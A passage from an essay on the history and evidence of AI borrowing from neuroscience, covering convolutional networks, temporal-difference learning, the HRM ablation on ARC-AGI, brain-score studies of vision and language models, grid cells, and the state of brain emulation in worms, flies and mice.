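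Engineers took more from the visual cortex. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in cats' brains while the animals looked at bars and edges. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells responded to the same edge anywhere within a small region, as if each were pooling the outputs of many simple cells. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima based a program called the Neocognitron on this arrangement, alternating layers of feature detectors with layers that pooled their outputs. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Convolutional networks of this kind dominated computer vision from 2012 until transformers began to replace them.

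Fukushima's neocognitron, an image-recognition network, is the best example of AI using the brain as a blueprint. It copied the visual cortex at the level of the algorithm by connecting each unit to only a small part of the image. Fukushima also made all the units that detect a given feature use the same weights, although real neurons have no known way of sharing weights across the field of view. Suppose a layer has one unit for each pixel of a 200 by 200 image. If every unit receives input from every pixel, the layer needs 1.6 billion weights. If each unit receives input from only a patch of five by five pixels, it needs a million. If the units also share their weights, it needs 25. Local connections therefore reduce the number of weights by a factor of 1,600, and sharing reduces it by another factor of 40,000.

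### Memory and reward

The Deep Q-Network, DeepMind's Atari-playing program, used a technique called experience replay. At each step of play, it stored the screen, the action it took, the reward it received and the screen that followed. It then trained on steps drawn at random from the last million. Training on them in order would have worked badly, because successive frames are nearly identical and the network would have overwritten what it had learned about other parts of the game.

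Hassabis and colleagues say that a theory of memory directly inspired experience replay. According to the theory, the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure and replays it during sleep or rest, so that the cortex can absorb it gradually without losing older memories. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992, three years before the best-known version of the theory appeared. Neuroscience may well have encouraged DeepMind to use a method that AI researchers already had.

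Temporal-difference learning came from psychologists' experiments on animals. A dog that has learned that a light means food can then learn to salivate at a bell that comes before the light, even if no food follows. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted a learning rule that would explain this. Their learner keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward will follow each situation. When it moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′ and receives reward *r*, it calculates an error,

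*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

and adds a small fraction of *δ* to *V*(*s*). The factor *γ* makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose *γ* is 1, the light already has a value of 1 and the bell has a value of 0. When the light follows the bell, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the learner corrects a tenth of each error, the bell's value rises to 0.1 although the dog has received no food. When no food follows the light, the error is −1 and the light's value falls to 0.9. As in animals, the bell therefore gains value at first but loses it if the food never comes back.

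In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning. At first the cells fired when a monkey received juice. Once it had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice failed to arrive, they briefly stopped firing when it was due. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and others recognised this pattern as *δ*, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. Neuroscientists still argue about the details, but the equation remains the leading explanation of how these cells behave. In this case AI helped neuroscience at least as much as neuroscience helped AI. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, call the relationship between the fields "a virtuous circle".

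Hassabis and colleagues think that discoveries like this can also help engineers decide which algorithms to work on. If the brain turns out to use a known algorithm, that algorithm is more likely to be worth improving, even if it doesn't yet work well. This is sensible advice, but engineers didn't need it to pursue temporal-difference learning. IBM's Gerald Tesauro used the method to build a strong backgammon program in 1992, before anyone had linked it to dopamine.

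More recent borrowings have had less effect. Synapses that store an important skill seem to become harder to change, and in 2017 DeepMind imitated this with a method called elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned one task, the method estimates how much each weight matters to that task. While the network learns a second task, the method pulls each weight back towards its old value, and it pulls hardest on the weights that matter most. This reduced forgetting when networks learned a sequence of Atari games. Nine years later, developers still normally keep a language model's weights fixed while people use it, so the borrowed idea has not solved the problem of learning new things without forgetting old ones.

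### What came from elsewhere

The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of backpropagation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Hassabis and colleagues are right that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate its importance for intelligence, in the 1980s. But they got it from mathematics, and brain anatomy makes it somewhat less likely that brains use it. To work out how much one unit contributed to an error, the program multiplies the error of each unit that the first unit feeds by the strength of the connection between them. A brain would need to send those errors backwards along connections of the same strengths, but a synapse mainly carries signals one way. In 2016, thirty years after engineers began using backpropagation, experiments showed that small networks can learn even if the backward connections have random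 strengths, which makes it more plausible that brains use some version of the method.

The transformer has a distant connection to the study of attention. Hassabis and colleagues describe networks that process one part of an image at a time, as the eye does, and note that translation programs had begun to use attention to select information from memory. The transformer's designers then made attention much less like its biological model. A person attends to a few things and ignores the rest, whereas a transformer scores each token against all the others it can draw on. Its designers also removed recurrence, which is common in the cortex, because a recurrent network has to process a sentence one word at a time. Without recurrence, they could train on all the words at once, which suits GPUs.

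Large-scale pretraining owes even less to neuroscience. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied how well people could guess the next letter of a text, and engineers working on speech recognition later built programs that predicted the next word. OpenAI and others then trained transformers on the same task with far more text and computation.

The historical case for borrowing from neuroscience is therefore strongest for AI's early period. Neuroscience gave AI the idea of a network of simple units and much of the design of convolutional networks, and the study of animals gave it much of reinforcement learning. The methods that distinguish today's leading systems mostly came from elsewhere. A review of successful borrowings can't show how often borrowing works, because it leaves out the brain-inspired programs that failed. To find out whether a borrowed feature helps,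 researchers have to remove it and measure the effect.

### Removing the hierarchy from a brain-inspired model

The cortex processes information in a hierarchy, with some regions changing slowly and others quickly. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a Singapore-based company, describes an attempt to reproduce this in an AI model. The model, known as HRM, has a slow module that plans and a fast one that works out the details. It has only 27 million parameters, and it attracted millions of views online in the summer of 2025.

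HRM was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM trained on about a thousand puzzles and reportedly solved 41 percent of the public test set. The HRM paper presents this result as a challenge to the non-hierarchical models that most AI developers prefer.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 percent, which ARC Prize considered impressive for its size, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 set. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also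 did more computation, which might explain some of the difference.

Most of the benefit came from a loop that the paper had discussed much less. HRM produces an answer, feeds it back in and tries to improve it, up to sixteen times. One round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered most during training. A model trained with sixteen passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without the loop, even when both answered in a single pass.

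ARC Prize also trained HRM on just the test-set puzzles, using their worked examples but not the final answers. The score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. HRM was therefore mainly learning to solve those particular puzzles rather than to reason generally, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose identification number wasn't in its training data.

Later work confirmed that the hierarchy was unnecessary. The Tiny Recursive Model repeatedly improves its answer using a single small network with 7 million parameters. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses suggesting that HRM's gains came largely from recurrence.

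Recurrence is brain-like too, as someone who favours copying the brain could point out, and Zador and colleagues had complained that language models lacked it. But engineers didn't need neuroscience to think of it. Newton's method for finding square roots also feeds each answer back in to get a better one. The idea from neuroscience still had some value, because it led Wang and colleagues to build a system that worked, even though they were mostly wrong about why it worked.

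### Comparing a network with a brain

Testing whether networks come to resemble brains requires a way to measure the resemblance. The usual method begins by showing the same pictures to an animal and a network. In one test that Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used, electrodes had recorded from 256 sites in monkeys' brains while the animals looked at 2,560 images. For each site, the researchers find the weighted sum of the network's internal activity that best predicts the recorded response:

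predicted response = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *z* is the activity of one unit. They fit the weights on 90 percent of the images and test the prediction on the rest. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

A neuron's response varies even when the input is the same, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest correlation the noise allows and divide the model's correlation by it. If a model's correlation is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.8, it scores 0.5. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, combines many such tests for different areas of the visual system and checks whether a network confuses the same objects that people and monkeys do.

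### Vision models stopped becoming more brain-like

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to recognise objects predicted the activity of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, better than a network trained directly on recordings of that activity. For several years, networks that classified images more accurately also matched the brain better. It seemed that improving image classifiers might be enough to explain the visual cortex.

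*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that as networks became more accurate at classifying images, they also became better at predicting the responses of monkeys' neurons, but only until they reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. At that point the best models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks did worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classified images better than people, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

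Linsley and colleagues think that the newer networks recognise objects differently from people. They had asked people to mark the parts of an image that helped them to identify it, and compared these with the parts that most influenced the networks. The two agreed much less for the most accurate networks, which often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. Networks matched the brain better when the researchers trained them to use the same parts as people, but making networks more accurate no longer has that effect.

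Gokce and Schrimpf found that a network's match to the brain levels off with more training computation rather than declining. They trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and fitted the curve *S* = 0.48 − 0.55/*C*^0.16, where *S* is how well a network matches the brain and *C* is the training computation in units of 10¹³ FLOP. On this curve, raising the computation from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP improves the score from about 0.39 to 0.45, and the score never exceeds 0.48.

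The curve for behaviour, *S* = 1 − 1.4/*C*^0.06, has no such ceiling, so with enough computation a network would make the same mistakes as a primate. But by this formula a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² FLOP, a million times Kaplan's limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The exact figure is very sensitive to rounding in the exponent, so it supports only the rough conclusion that reaching such a score by scaling these networks would take far too much computation to be practical.

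A larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), supports the plateau. It used eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys and from several kinds of human brain scan. In all eight, more pretraining helped at first and then stopped helping. Published networks that the researchers had kept aside as a check followed the same curves, which makes the plateau a safer conclusion than the decline. Some of the plateau may come from the method, however. The largest improvement came from using more brain recordings to fit the weighted sums, so a low score doesn't always mean that the network lacks something.

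Gokce and colleagues also found that CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex, matched the brain fairly well after very little training, while vision transformers started far behind. With more training the difference shrank, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. As with convolution, structure borrowed from the brain helps most when data is scarce, and a network with less of it can catch up if it is trained on enough examples.

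### Language models and brain scans

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and others applied the same method to language. They compared 43 models with recordings of people reading or listening, and found that GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, predicted all the variation in one dataset that could be predicted despite the noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also seemed to predict brain activity better, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain works by prediction. Models with random weights did surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer's design was somewhat brain-like even before training.

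Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a flaw in how the earlier researchers had divided the data. Sentences from one passage could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly during a scan, so recordings made a few seconds before or after a test sentence reveal much of the brain's response to it.

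To see how much this mattered, the same group built a model that contained no information about language, only about which moments were close together in the same passage. In Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, this model did as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three original datasets. The group then kept whole passages apart and tried to explain what remained with simple information, such as a word's position and how quickly words arrived. For one dataset, they also added a list of numbers for each word that stayed the same regardless of context.

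| What people did | Kind of recording | GPT2-XL's predictions explained by closeness in time (original method) | Explained by simple features (stricter method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read short passages | Brain scan | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Read single sentences | Electrodes on the brain | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Listened to stories | Brain scan | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Position and word rate also explained almost everything that the untrained model had predicted. Under the stricter method, contextual models that were better at predicting words were not reliably better at predicting brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these three datasets, and note that studies with longer stories often find the link. They add that the brain may represent a word's position in a sentence, so a result that correlates with position is not necessarily a mistake.

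*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) set a much harder test. A model had to beat several kinds of scrambled or random features, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose the right predictions when researchers removed a particular feature, and come close to the agreement between one brain recording and another. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed. But in one dataset, one person's brain activity also failed a version of the test when used as the model for another person's, so failing the test is weak evidence that language models are unlike brains.

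Other findings suggest that part of the resemblance is real. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations hold when researchers measure similarity differently, and appear only in models trained on human language. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), successive layers of language models matched successive moments in the brain's response to speech. Untrained models showed no such order, and models that could look ahead to later words showed it much less clearly. That result would be hard to explain by simple features like word rate.

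Language models have gone on improving after their resemblance to the brain's language areas stopped growing. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight sizes of model at 34 points during training. A model's match with these areas rose as it learned grammar and levelled off early, while its knowledge and reasoning continued to improve. Larger models didn't reliably match better. But people do most of their reasoning outside the language areas, and patients who lose their language after brain damage can often still do mathematics. So a model that was becoming better at reasoning might resemble other parts of the brain more closely, though this study wasn't designed to test that.

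### Grid cells

The most striking claimed resemblance between AI and the brain concerns how animals find their way. A grid cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat is at any of many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists reported these cells in 2005 and believe they help an animal track its position from its own movements, a process called path integration. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere trained networks to do path integration and found units with similar patterns. Nobody had designed the patterns, so evolution and engineering seemed to have reached the same solution.

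The result depended on choices the researchers made. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that such networks almost always learn the task but almost never develop grid-like units, unless the trainer picks the desired output carefully. In the influential version, the network had to predict the activity of imaginary cells, each excited at one spot and suppressed in a ring around it. That shape favours patterns that repeat at a certain distance, and a rule against negative activity then favours triangular patterns over square ones. Real place cells, the neurons these targets stood for, don't fit that shape well. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin.

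Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had helped to develop this approach, replied to the first critique, and the critics answered with two rebuttals. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) argue that researchers now agree on more than the dispute suggests. Grid cells come in groups whose members have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts. A step north from a place where one cell fires always leads to a place where the same neighbour fires, so the brain can use the same rule to update the rat's position everywhere. A code designed only to record position efficiently doesn't develop such groups. Models do develop them if they must also update the position after each movement, distinguish places precisely, and work within biological limits, such as firing rates that must be low and can't be negative.

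In a newer model, the outcome is still sensitive to the model's design. The networks in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) developed grid-like cells from every random starting point, even without direct information about movement. But one change to the model reduced the number of clear grid cells from 58 to 3, and another left none, while place cells still appeared. Networks can reach the brain's solution when their task and limits are close enough to an animal's. A navigation system in a data centre has different limits, since it has no need to avoid negative numbers and can use satellite positioning.

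### What resemblance would show about AGI

A high brain score means that a network holds information in a form from which a simple formula can recover the brain's activity. It doesn't show that the network calculates or learned that information the way the brain does. Different networks can fit the same data about equally well. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* simulated answers from each of twenty vision models in turn and checked whether the usual method could tell which model had produced them. The best-fitting model wasn't always the one that had produced the answers.

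If many networks designed without drawing on the brain came to match it more closely as they became more capable, Cannell would have good evidence that AGI will be brain-like in at least some respects. This would not prove that AGI must be brain-like, since untried designs might also work. It would also be poor evidence that engineers should copy the brain, because the networks in these studies learned by backpropagation, on chips, from photographs or text, and any resemblance arose without anyone imitating a cortex.

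Evidence that a capable system need not work like the brain is easier to find, because one example is enough. Such systems already exist in vision. The most accurate networks use different parts of a picture than people do, and they match the activity of monkeys' neurons no better than older, less accurate networks do. But labelling photographs is a narrow task, and AGI might need abilities that only the brain's approach can practically provide. Brain scores can't settle this yet, because they cover perception and language much better than planning or invention.

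The most direct way to test whether AI needs to resemble the brain would be to make a system less brain-like and see whether it becomes less capable. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) comes close to this by retraining language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text. The models then did worse on other language tasks, which the paper takes as evidence that resembling the brain is necessary for linguistic skill. A simpler explanation is that the retraining damaged the models' information about grammar and meaning. A person's brain activity reflects the grammar and meaning of what they hear, so damaging that information may be the easiest way to make a model predict brain activity badly. Any system that understands language would need that information, whatever its design.

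An engineer might still want a system to resemble people for practical reasons. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians by the same features that human drivers use would make mistakes those drivers could anticipate. But Linsley and colleagues think that unfamiliar visual strategies may be highly valuable for reading medical scans, since a machine that detects only what a radiologist sees can't add much.

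## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Engineers who borrow from the brain have to decide which of its features matter. They can choose badly, as the designers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did, or rely on a wrong explanation, as the architect of the Eastgate Centre did with termite mounds. Brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer, would avoid most of these decisions. If the copy thought as the original did, people would have built an AGI without a theory of intelligence, much as a scribe can copy a manuscript in a language he can't read.

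*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. Asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain could recall the memory or report that it was missing.

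### From tissue to program

To copy a brain, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, both to learn how the cells behave and to have something to check the copy against. After the animal's death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Programmers then write equations for the cells and synapses, adjust the unknown constants to fit the recordings, and connect the program to a body, usually a simulated one. Finally, they compare the simulation's activity and behaviour with the animal's.

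None of these steps requires anyone to know how a brain plans or understands language. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares brain emulation to a program that reproduces an old games console on a laptop. The programmer copies the logic of the console's processor and memory, and the console's games then run correctly, including ones the programmer has never seen. But console parts are simple, and their behaviour is known exactly. Anyone emulating a brain needs similarly reliable knowledge of neurons and synapses, and has to find out which details they can safely leave out.

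### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is the natural place to start because it has only 302 neurons. John White and his colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after about fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map combined pieces of five worms.

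Forty years later, no program reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling but not the worm's ability to follow a chemical gradient or learn. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since an ordinary laptop can handle equations for 302 neurons.

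But a wiring map leaves out most of the numbers in those equations. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. Most of the worm's neurons seem to use graded signals rather than spikes, and physiologists have measured only a small subset of the ion channels that shape those signals. OpenWorm had to estimate many of the missing values from other species.

The map also omits signals that don't pass through synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, molecules that can spread from one neuron to others it doesn't touch. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* offers a draft map of the network these molecules form and finds it densely connected. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs,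 about a quarter of all possible pairs in the worm. Signals did not travel as models based on anatomy predicted, partly because some bypassed the synapses.

The worm is therefore strong evidence that a wiring map isn't enough, but weaker evidence against emulation, because nobody has yet collected the other data emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one of the larger studies recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms, for only 16 minutes each and at fewer than two images a second.

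### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreaders put 33 person-years into the first version, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the map into a working model in about the simplest way possible. Every neuron obeys the same two equations,

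*τ*ₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g* and *τ*ₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*,

where *v* is the neuron's voltage and *g* is the input it is receiving. The voltage rests at *v*₀ = −52 millivolts. If it rises above −45, the neuron fires a spike and resets. The time constants *τ*ₘ and *τ*ₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. A spike that arrives through *n* synapses changes *g* by 0.275*n* millivolts, upwards or downwards according to whether the sending neuron's transmitter excites or inhibits. Solving the equations shows that a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most connections are far weaker, so a neuron normally needs several inputs close together.

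The model ignores the shapes of neurons and nearly all their chemistry. When Shiu's team activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the activity still spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, but this was not a prediction, because the team had chosen the constant 0.275 so that sugar would activate that neuron. The model did predict which other neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of these predictions. Those results are the best evidence so far that copying structure can reproduce function.

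### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate. Its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds the program read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands from the brain, such as the pair for turning, and passed the commands to existing controllers for walking and grooming. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control these movements, and Eon simulated none of them. The company described the visual activity in its video as "somewhat decorative".

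*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script would have produced much the same video by making the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group made a similar point with a "digital sphinx", a worm's connectome connected to a fly's body through a network trained to imitate real flies. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the body walked like a fly. Training can hide what the wiring contributes in other models too. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into a trained controller for its body, but even if the body walked well, that wouldn't show that the fly's wiring was responsible.

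Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used no training. They used a newer map that covers one female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept Shiu's constants and put the network in the NeuroMechFly body. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. With the real wiring, the flies reached 95 percent of the sources. They reached 18 percent when the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections.

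Minnick's team acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show the connectome working out which way to turn. They had written two rules by hand. One set the activity of the sensory neurons. The other turned the network's output into movement, partly by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right and steering accordingly. The network influenced this steering through a single number called the valence, which is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. Both kinds are output neurons of the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells.

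Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment to separate the two contributions.

| Condition | Sources reached out of 32, Minnick and colleagues | Sources reached out of 32, Muñoz Arias |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, steering rule off | – | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, valence fixed at +1 | – | 23.5 |
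| Shuffled wiring, valence fixed at +1 | – | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled, valence fixed at +1 | – | 24.8 |

The rebuilt fly scored lower than the original, but the results still clearly show that the wiring determined whether the fly was attracted to the smell (the valence) and the steering rule guided it there. Without the rule, the real wiring did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the valence fixed, shuffled wiring did as well as the real wiring.

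### What the fly's wiring can and can't do

Muñoz Arias also ran the female map and a newer male one, each with about 160,000 neurons, with less help. Sugar made both flies extend their mouthparts. When something pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted, and this reflex survived in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. The male network sent a take-off signal when a dark disc loomed on one side. But neither fly could stand or coordinate its six legs, and in free flight the simulated body tipped over within about a quarter of a second. Walking and stable flight needed engineered or trained controllers, although the connectomes could steer those controllers.

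Some of what is missing is easy to identify. A fly escapes a threat when a large neuron called the giant fibre activates the neuron for its jump muscle. The female map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, far too few to activate the jump neuron in the model. In a real fly, gap junctions carry most of the signal. Minnick and colleagues added an artificial link between the two neurons on each side. The jump neuron began to respond when the link was as strong as 104 synapses, and it responded to every giant fibre spike at 208.

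Leaving out gap junctions also distorts the model's sense of smell. The model treats certain cells as exciting their neighbours only through chemical synapses, when much of that signal is electrical. As a result, any odour activated about 68 percent of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone. Minnick's team could still train the simulated fly to avoid a smell by weakening some synapses, but it learned almost as well when the punishment came without the smell. It learned properly only after they cut the strength of one class of connection to 15 percent. They needed to know how a fly's brain normally behaves to recognise these faults.

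The fly may not need a perfect copy of every connection. When Muñoz Arias swapped the partners of neurons within the same cell type, the feeding response survived, but it nearly disappeared when he shuffled the synapse counts. This fits Zador's idea that genes specify wiring rules for types of cell. The leg reflex, however, usually did depend on the exact partners, so no single level of detail seems right for the whole nervous system.

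### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The sample has nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain, but makes up only about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain by volume. Before removing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare wiring with activity in the same animal. They found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other.

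This is a great help to anyone looking for principles, but the cube couldn't run on its own. Many of its inputs come from neurons outside it, and people have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of its cells. The project's researchers also trained an artificial network to predict how the mouse's neurons would respond to new videos. The network predicts the responses well, but in Zanichelli's terms it is a simulation, because it learned from the recordings and doesn't copy the wiring.

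### The Human Brain Project

The most famous attempt to simulate a brain began long before such maps existed. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. The European Union then backed his plan to simulate a human brain. The Human Brain Project began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion planned over a decade, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. Markram promised a supercomputer simulation of the whole human brain within ten years. Supporters expected it to help explain brain diseases and inspire new kinds of computer.

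In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and it turned towards building tools for other researchers. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without producing the promised simulation. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, two large neuromorphic computers, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors were testing for planning epilepsy surgery.

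The closest result to the original plan was Blue Brain's 2015 model of a piece of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses. Blue Brain had no connectome of that tissue, so it placed the cells according to statistics from many animals and worked out likely synapses from where the cells' branches came close together. Because there was no connectome to copy, the Human Brain Project's failure is poor evidence about copying, and better evidence against the idea that a large enough computer can make up for missing data.

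### What a larger copy would cost

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. AI has since cut tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, which could make proofreading about as cheap as imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall below a billion dollars.

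Computers are less of a problem, at least for small brains. Zanichelli's team calculate that simulating a whole mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one GPU can supply, but also one or two terabytes of memory, more than a single GPU has. At the same rates per neuron, a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly thirty to three hundred times Carlsmith's central estimate for matching what a brain does. Emulation is an inefficient way to get intelligence, because the computer has to simulate the cells' behaviour whether or not it contributes to thought.

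Activity data is the hardest to get, because researchers have to record a living brain while it works, whereas they can take years to scan a dead one. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain, half of the worm's neurons and about 1 percent of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli's team therefore want to learn, in small animals, how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then apply what they learn to mammals. Emulation needs this theory of neurons, though it would not be a theory of intelligence.

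The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that a faithful copy of a brain with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, says a human emulation is likely a few decades away. Unless AI greatly speeds up the work, some other method will probably produce AGI first. Emulation could still appeal to people worried about safety, because an accurate copy of a person would keep that person's motives, including the social instincts that Byrnes fears a brain-like AGI would lack.

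### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

A detailed copy might also help researchers find the principles of intelligence, since they could record every cell and repeat any experiment. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) tested whether such complete access would be enough. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple computers and Atari games, in place of a brain. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its wires and 3,510 transistors, and built a simulation from the map. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

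First the researchers disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. A little under half made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. Some stopped only one game, because they do simple jobs that only that game happened to need. A careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Other transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the screen, much as a visual neuron responds to light, but had no direct role in producing the picture. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these also meant very little. A method that reduced all the activity to a few patterns did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but only someone who already knew the design could have recognised them.

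None of these methods produced what an engineer would call an explanation, such as how the chip fetches an instruction, adds two numbers and stores the result. This weakens the case for trying to extract the brain's principles by collecting more data and analysing it with current methods.

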